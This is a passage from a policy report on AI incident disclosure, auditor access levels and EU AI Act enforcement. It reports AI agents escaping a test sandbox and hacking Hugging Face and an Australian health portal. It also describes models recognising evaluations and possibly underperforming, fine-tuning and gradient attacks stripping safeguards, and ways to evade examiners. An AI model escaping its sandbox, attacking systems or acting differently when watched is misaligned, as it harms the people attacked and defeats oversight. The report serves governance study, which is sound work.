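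OpenAI's email was quite usable when it came. In it, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's security team could use this to confirm the vulnerability within days. But the email covered only one portal. Two weeks later OpenAI acknowledged "activity involving several Australian government websites and services", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent had tried to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

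The government then caused further delay. Information Age reports that the security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and that nine days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to understand it. A named office with staff on call might have shortened that nine-day delay, which a legal deadline for OpenAI would not have affected.

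Ministers acted once they learned of the breach. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 23 September and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and began investigating why its own systems had not detected the intrusion. The documents tabled in parliament show that staff worried OpenAI would go public first, so publicity was probably a large part of why the government acted.

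### What OpenAI told the EU about Hugging Face

OpenAI was much quicker to notify the European Commission in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own. On 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that OpenAI had told them before going public, and so had Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

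The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the officials are right, OpenAI met that deadline even if the five days are counted from Hugging Face's announcement, which had not named OpenAI. At the time, the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, but it was due to gain that power on 2 August.

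Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that nobody knows how to treat a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment but didn't. The exemption also looks weaker if one of the models was already on sale, and Swissinfo describes only one of the two models involved as still awaiting release.

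The definition of a serious incident is a separate obstacle. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta doubt that the hack involved any of these. Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

The American state laws are even less likely to cover the hack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the only category that doesn't require actual harm, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents got around their restrictions, but the public reports didn't make clear whether they had tried to hide this. The behavior must also fall outside what the test was meant to elicit, and the attack on a real company probably does, since the test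 was designed to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition to meet is showing that a hack with limited damage raises the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that an official often needs the details of an incident to decide whether it meets these conditions, but the developer only has to supply the details if it does.

OpenAI seems to have read its EU reporting duty narrowly. In May its agents also used RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent security researchers later alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly found flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).

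In another case, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board between May and July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report this incident either. But ABC Color, relaying a news agency's story, reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI when journalists asked about the wiki. He wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

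Either way, outsiders were able to bring both cases to light because the agents left traces on public websites. An agent that misbehaved on a private network would leave less for volunteers to find, so the share of reportable incidents that developers report is unknown and hard to estimate from the public cases.

A filed report may also be inadequate. In October the AI Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic is also under investigation, while Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes the step as a demand for detailed information from both companies. The AI Office did much more than New York City did with its hiring audits, and it could do so because it has the power to ask follow-up questions. An incident report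 under the American state laws needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could leave out, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

One proposal would let a developer send a brief notice at first and a full account once the incident is under control. This would have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to understand the facts.

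### Whether liability makes disclosure work in the long run

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it works slowly. A company that publishes a safety framework or reports an incident makes claims on the record. If those claims turn out to be false, a prosecutor or an injured person can use them years later. On this view, it matters less that nobody in an emergency-management office reads the reports closely today.

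The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI in particular. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, so it may be hard to hold anyone liable when an agent breaks into a computer on its own. It is easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement about the break-in, because a person wrote it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia and its later public statement differ on whether the model accessed credentials. But the comparison depends on an email that ABC News obtained, and California's ban on misleading statements would probably not help, because it concerns catastrophic risk.

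Liability also depends on a company having promised something definite, which gives developers that expect enforcement a reason to keep their wording ambiguous. California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

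The threat of liability can also stop a company from disclosing anything. New York employers could choose not to publish audits, and the near-absence of bad ratios among the published ones suggests that some made that choice. AI developers must publish a framework, but they have similar discretion over reporting incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The Commission has tried to ease this concern by stating that filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But OpenAI's experience suggests that reporting can still bring scrutiny, since the AI Office is investigating it over the one incident it clearly reported.

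Another problem is that the state laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for only five years. Evidence may be needed long after that, as it was in the tobacco cases, where courts took decades to establish what the companies had known about smoking.

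## Levels of access to a model, and what each can establish

A regulator that can test a model no longer has to take the developer's word for how it behaves. But a week of typing prompts justifies very different conclusions from months of studying the weights. Researchers describe these levels of access in terms borrowed from software testing. Testers with black-box access send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access they also see some signals from inside the model, and with white-box access they see everything inside it, including the weights. Testers may also get material that isn't part of the model, such as training data, code, internal documents and conversations with staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access.

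### What testers can do with each kind of access

Black-box testers can run standard sets of questions, write prompts by hand to get round the safeguards, or use software to search for such prompts. Before a release they often see more than customers do. The developer may switch off the filters, show them the chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), or let them try a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, because the testers see only text. But it is a big improvement on a customer's account, because a helpful-only version helps to show whether a model that doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus has been trained to refuse or lacks the knowledge.

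A black-box tester can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to show that ability once, but can't prove that an ability is missing, because a better prompt might have brought it out. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match the reasoning that produced them.

The log-probability is a useful grey-box signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model starts its answer to a question about bomb-making with "Sure" one time in a million. A black-box tester would have to ask the question about three million times to have a 95% chance of seeing this, but a tester with the full list of probabilities can read the one for "Sure" after asking once. Commercial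 interfaces show probabilities for at most the few most likely tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI's interface listed 20 and Anthropic's listed none.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples that the tester chooses. Developers often train a model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge, but this can leave the knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safeguards. A tester can do the same to find out whether the model still has the knowledge. The result can mislead, because the tester may choose the wrong examples and miss an ability, or use so many that the training teaches the model something it didn't know.

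White-box testers also see activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. Software can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box search relies mostly on guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, a halfway arrangement in which testers can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

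Another white-box method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model did or didn't pander. But if a probe can't predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently. This isn't proof, since a better probe might succeed. For the same reason, white-box testers can't certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

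An examiner needs documents, training data and access to staff to establish facts that lie outside the model. By searching widely used public datasets, researchers found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An examiner with the training data can also check whether it contains the test questions, in which case a high score may only reflect memorization. Outsiders can use the developer's own test results to see where it has already looked, and then look elsewhere. Engineers can say whether anyone follows the written procedure. However, none of this material shows what the model does, and the company usually chooses which documents and which engineers to offer.

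Researchers use the labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count a view of some activations or probabilities as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, in black-box access. A test report is therefore more useful if it lists exactly what the testers saw.

### How much a clean result proves

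Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts, each drawn independently and at random from the ways people really use it, and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline rate solves the equation

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

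and comes to about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* clean trials, the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a model used 100 million times a day, that result is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the model would fail 1,000 times a day, and the tester would still have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 300 million clean trials.

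Even this calculation is too favorable to the test, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If one conversation in 1,000 takes place in a language the tester never tried, and the model fails in a tenth of those, it fails 10,000 times a day. The tester could run a billion prompts in other languages without detecting those failures. Running 10,000 slight variations on 50 prompts has a similar flaw, because the trials are not independent.

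The average failure rate matters little for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will keep trying prompts until one works, and may then share it with others. Testers therefore act like attackers and report how hard it was to break the safeguards. This is more informative about misuse, but it has no equivalent of the rule of three. If a team fails to break the safeguards in three weeks, that is evidence of what a team of similar skill can do in that time, but a more skilled team might succeed in an afternoon.

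### Models that recognize a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which looks increasingly doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 records of chats and longer computer tasks came from tests or real use; 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random test record and a random real one, the weakest model would rate the test record as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best model about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did best.

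Li and colleagues measured whether models recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act differently because of it. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves, assuming that the models answered honestly. They also cite evidence about unprompted behavior. In some tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was being evaluated up to a third of the time. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, models changed their safety-related behavior.

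A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences. It may also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. In the example of 10,000 clean trials, if the model recognized the prompts as tests, the trials would show only how it behaves in tests, and the limit of 3 in 10,000 would not apply to its behavior with customers.

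More access gives testers some ways to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Reading the chain of thought is the simplest, but it catches only what the model writes down, and models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. White-box testers can suppress the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, then rerun the test to see whether the model's behavior changes. Testers can also make a test look more like ordinary use by taking a real conversation, deleting the original model's last reply and having the model being tested write its own. For a closed model, the developer holds most of the conversations, so an outsider would need its help. Li and colleagues found that some clues remain with this technique, because the rest of the conversation keeps the style of the model that originally wrote it.

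### The argument for going beyond black-box tests

Much of the current argument about access comes from a paper Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024. As far as anyone publicly knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had until then relied on black-box access and limited documents. Proposals for audits often didn't specify a level of access. Companies had also lobbied on the question. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

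The paper argues on statistical grounds that testing a finite number of prompts can't guarantee good behavior without further assumptions. It also argues that black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as a model apart from its filter. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester who does find a flaw learns little about its cause, so the developer may fix only the examples in the report.

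Some of the paper's best evidence comes from attacks on closed models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Attackers can therefore use white-box methods indirectly, so it seems odd to deny those methods to the people checking the safeguards. But the paper concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written with human guidance are among the most effective attacks.

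*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes the opposing view that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that stronger access needs a specific justification. Black-box tests work on models of any internal design and carry fewer security risks. They also examine the system's actual behavior, and the paper claims that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim was easier to accept in October 2024, before most of the research on models that recognize when they are being tested. It also fails if the developer later changes the filters or instructions around the model.

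Newer experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which researchers modified a model's weights or activations and found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. But these studies all used open models. As of January 2026, no external evaluator appeared to have tried white-box access on a closed model, so nobody outside the companies knows how much it would add there. The British and American testers who found universal jailbreaks used special versions of the filters and the filters' scores, which is much less than white-box access.

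On this evidence, grey-box access seems preferable for most purposes, because log-probabilities and fine-tuning add a lot to what testers can learn and expose less of the model than white-box access does. White-box access is most justified when the concern is that a model hides what it can do, because testers then can't trust the text it produces.

### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

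The EU Code of Practice commits signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't define "appropriate". (The AI Office's own power to demand access comes from the AI Act.) To clarify what access evaluators need, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
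|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to turn off filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; the standing instructions given to the model; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Adds tool configurations, settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and safety datasets |
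| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. The Code uses these three phrases for standards that could count as appropriate, and the researchers matched them to what developers had publicly said they provide. For AL1, they also go slightly beyond the text. The Code explicitly calls for access to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to their chains of thought, when outsiders monitor a model after release. The researchers infer that the same should apply before release because the security risks and costs are similar. That inference is sensible,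 but a developer could dispute it. They also caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code.

Practice falls furthest short in the time evaluators get. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. In a week, testers can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones for the specific model or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents also help little if testers don't have time to read them.

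The dimensions of access can partly make up for one another. A tester who sees log-probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision, which saves time. But Charnock and colleagues doubt they are full substitutes. For example, a black-box tester will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even with the complete training data.

Charnock and colleagues make a fair case that AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. Developers had already offered most of its elements to someone, though not necessarily all together. A government that wanted to make the Code more specific could start by requiring AL2 and the 20 days for major releases.

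### Assurance levels for whole companies

A thorough examination of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal research model has more permissions and weaker safeguards. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out in small steps as an agent. A company may also guard its public interface but protect its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model with no safeguards.

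Unlike the access levels, the four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company, including whether it is lying. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might know that model extremely well and still be unable to say whether the company is secretly training another.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
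|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Models | Black-box access to several versions of a system | Grey-box access to key systems, with safeguards removed as needed | White-box access to all models | Also tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware |
| Company | Written statements, a limited set of documents, interviews with key staff | Safety documents, records of decisions and computing power, interviews across departments | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice |
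| Should detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Could miss | Any intentional concealment | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Completely new methods of evasion |
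| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks the records to see whether the company followed its release procedure. AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which tracks what all the company's computing power was used for. A large training run needs so many processors for so long that omitting it from otherwise honest accounts should leave a noticeable amount of computing power unexplained.

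At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company is actively trying to cheat. They would run destructive tests on hardware samples to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and tentatively dated the two highest levels to early and late 2027. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Its cost estimates are loose, and several of its many contributors work for organizations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. Still, even several million dollars a year is little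 for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training one model. The shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to let them in are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

The right level for a regulator to request depends partly on how much it trusts the developer. AAL-1 is reasonable when the developer is cooperative and the main danger is an honest mistake. It is nearly useless when the regulator suspects the developer of hiding something, because it can't detect intentional concealment.

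### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Test results apply to the released version of a model only if testers examined that version. Developers have innocent reasons to change a model between testing and release, and they may change it substantially over 20 business days. Even if the weights stay the same, a new tool, a looser filter or different standing instructions can alter what the system does. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

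Most research on identity checks aims to catch providers that charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tried the obvious methods on open models, and most failed. Models asked to identify themselves gave their family but rarely their exact size, and hidden instructions often got them to claim another name. Classifiers used to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy were right about half the time, no better than chance. The model and its copy also scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. A statistical comparison of outputs could detect a compressed copy of a larger model, but not if the provider used the copy for only a fifth of its answers.

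Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence of any software method, but they vary slightly with the hardware, and the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Ordinary customers of a closed model have no such copy, though an official examiner might be able to use the version the developer supplies for testing.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a procedure that would fit this situation. The examiner asks the trusted version the same questions many times, records how often it gives each one-word answer, and later asks the live service those questions. If the two sets of answers differ by more than a preset threshold, the examiner rejects the claim that the models are the same. An examiner could collect the first answers during a pre-release test and the later ones through a normal customer account. Brundage and colleagues include this general kind of check, which they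 call statistical model signatures, at AAL-2.

Such checks can raise false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing methods compare the live service with a single reference setup, so an honest provider that changes its standing instructions can appear to be cheating. False alarms would be common in safety testing, where examiners use versions with the safeguards off. Examiners would also need a second reference copy, set up exactly as customers will get it.

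The checks can also miss a substitution if the developer recognizes the examiner's questions and sends them to the tested model, while giving everyone else a different one. Using new questions and ordinary-looking accounts makes this harder. *KBF* (2026), which presents another fingerprinting method, notes that the chance of detection depends on how much traffic the provider diverts and which model it substitutes.

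Hardware offers a firmer check. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and issue a signed statement of what they have loaded. The examiner would compute a hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. After release, the examiner would compare it with the hash reported by the processors that serve the public. Cai and colleagues found that, for a small model, using the sealed area reduced output by less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once, but by about 15% when it handled one at a time.

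Using a hardware-signed statement requires the developer to set up the system and the examiner to trust the chip maker. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defenses for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A regulator would therefore need the developer's agreement or a legal power to require the setup. The signed statement should also cover the system's filters and standing instructions, or it will miss changes to them.

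Even a perfect match covers only the service that the examiner checked, and not the models that the developer uses in-house.

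## Legal powers to demand information and access

An examiner who wants a model's weights, more time for testing or a change to the developer's servers needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to provide it. The European Union has the most comprehensive law of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Its AI Office carries out most of this enforcement.

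The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, in its guidelines, warns companies that have not signed the EU Code of Practice to expect more requests than signatories and to answer in more detail. Meta was then the most prominent of these companies.

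### Requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents that providers must already keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying with the Act. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list what the provider has to send, set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider "shall supply" the information, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents.

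The additional information is probably more useful than the documents. For example, no standard document contains the number of hours that passed before OpenAI noticed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission can ask for that figure because it bears on whether OpenAI assesses and reduces the risks of its models, as Article 55 requires. SB 53 gives the Californian office that receives incident reports no comparable right to send questions back.

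Officials can use this power only to check compliance, not to learn more generally where the technology is going. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own tasks, which are somewhat broader. Officials also have to know what to ask. In August the Commission opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build other firms' models into their products. If these work, they will give officials leads that they couldn't get through their legal powers alone.

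### Evaluations and their two legal grounds

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself, after consulting a board of the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds:

- to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from a model that the Act classes as posing them, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

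The first ground covers any general-purpose model but requires the AI Office to request information first. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen and, when asked for evidence, sends three pages describing one short test. The AI Office could reasonably call that insufficient and run its own tests. The second ground needs no earlier request. If panel members find signs that a model can copy itself to other computers, the AI Office can act even if the developer has answered every question.

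The first ground gives developers a reason to answer fully, since an incomplete reply can lead to an inspection. It also lets them stall by answering slowly and at great length while officials work out whether anything is missing. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", and no court has yet interpreted the term.

### How far the access can go

Article 92 mentions APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model), source code and "further appropriate technical means". Developers could have disputed what the last phrase meant, but in July 2026 the European Commission resolved much of the ambiguity with detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

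Under Article 2 of these rules, the Commission can order access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the state of the system while using it. It can also order every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These powers reach AL3, the highest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale, and access to the hosting infrastructure goes beyond it. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who only want to know how often a model refuses to write malware would struggle to justify demanding its weights.

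The Commission may also set minimum speeds for the service it receives, which can determine whether a test is practical. For example, ruling out a failure rate above one in 100 million uses requires 300 million trials without a failure. These would take nine and a half years at one prompt a second, but three and a half days at a thousand prompts a second.

Another provision lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of the examiners' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it harder for a developer to train its model to pass the tests. It helps less against a developer that, after release, diverts the examiners' questions to a safer model, because examiners who check the public service through an ordinary customer account leave the same logs as any customer. Someone must also verify that the logging is off,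 which requires access to the hosting infrastructure.

Under Article 3, the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and keep what they see secure, and the provider may object to their appointment. The Commission only has to take past contracts into account, so they do not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably deliberate, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models mostly gained it by working with the developers, and a strict rule would exclude many of them. Article 4 lets the Commission pick experts from a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

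These rules concern access to models, and nothing in Articles 91 to 93 expressly lets officials enter an office or interview an engineer. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, those powers are in Article 75a of the Act, which covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These include systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which should cover ChatGPT and Claude as products. The AI Office may therefore be able to enter a company's offices and interview its engineers by investigating a product, but it is unclear how far it could use what it learns in a case about the model.

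### Corrective measures and emergency orders

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes all of these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

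The list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties for the most powerful models. If officials learn from a reply that a developer protects its weights badly, on a plain reading they can't order it to comply with Article 55. They have to run an evaluation first, fine the developer, or restrict the model, which has no stated precondition except that it be necessary and appropriate. The evaluation power is therefore more important than it looks, because the AI Office can't order specific safety improvements without first evaluating the model.

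During the talks that may precede a measure, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. This process is quick, but it depends on the provider fearing what would happen otherwise.

Article 5 of the July rules allows the Commission to take interim measures, including ordering a model kept off the market, before it has opened formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have found an apparent infringement of the Act, so a dangerous model that breaks no rule doesn't qualify. Developers might challenge the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim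 measures, and the Act provides only for the Commission to write detailed arrangements for proceedings.

These powers all work best against models on sale. For example, an order to withdraw a model from the market has little effect on one that only the developer's employees and agents use.

### Fines, and how likely detection has to be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, refusing to comply with a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignored requests and refused access, but Article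 101 does not include one.

Setting the same maximum fine for refusing access as for other offenses is sensible. If the fine for refusing access were capped at 1% of turnover, a company that expected an evaluation to reveal an offense carrying a 3% fine would pay less by keeping the examiners out.

Whether the maximum is high enough depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. It has a bad safety result, and by hiding it and launching on time it gains €150 million. The maximum fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected fine is *p* × €600 million, and hiding the result stops paying when

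*p* × 600 ≥ 150, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.25.

So detection must be at least 25% likely. This assumes that the company cares only about its expected profit, that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine once it detects the concealment, and that the company pays immediately. It also assumes that the company keeps the €150 million even if caught and has no other losses, such as lost customers or the cost of lawsuits. Changing just one of these assumptions changes this threshold considerably.

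| Change to the example | Detection must be at least |
|---|---|
| None | 25% likely |
| The company also loses the €150 million if caught | 20% likely |
| The fine is a third of the maximum, €200 million | 75% likely |
| The company pays the maximum five years later, and discounts future money at 10% a year | 40% likely |
| The fine is €120 million | No probability is high enough |

In this example, "detection" also requires officials to ask the right question, prove intent or negligence, and defend the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the chance of success is 60% at each of these three steps, the overall chance is about 22%, which makes concealment profitable.

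The third row is probably closer to reality than the first, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate and regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender. The company also benefits from a time limit, since the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, but officials will not send one unless they suspect a violation.

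The maximum fine can be too low to deter a small developer, even one certain to be fined. It is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up that stands to gain €20 million from a launch would still gain €5 million after paying the fine.

Losing the market is a bigger threat. If a fifth of the large developer's turnover came from the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €1 billion in sales, though less than that in profit. But developers have to believe that the Commission would do it. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology, as reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

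### The first requests, August to December 2026

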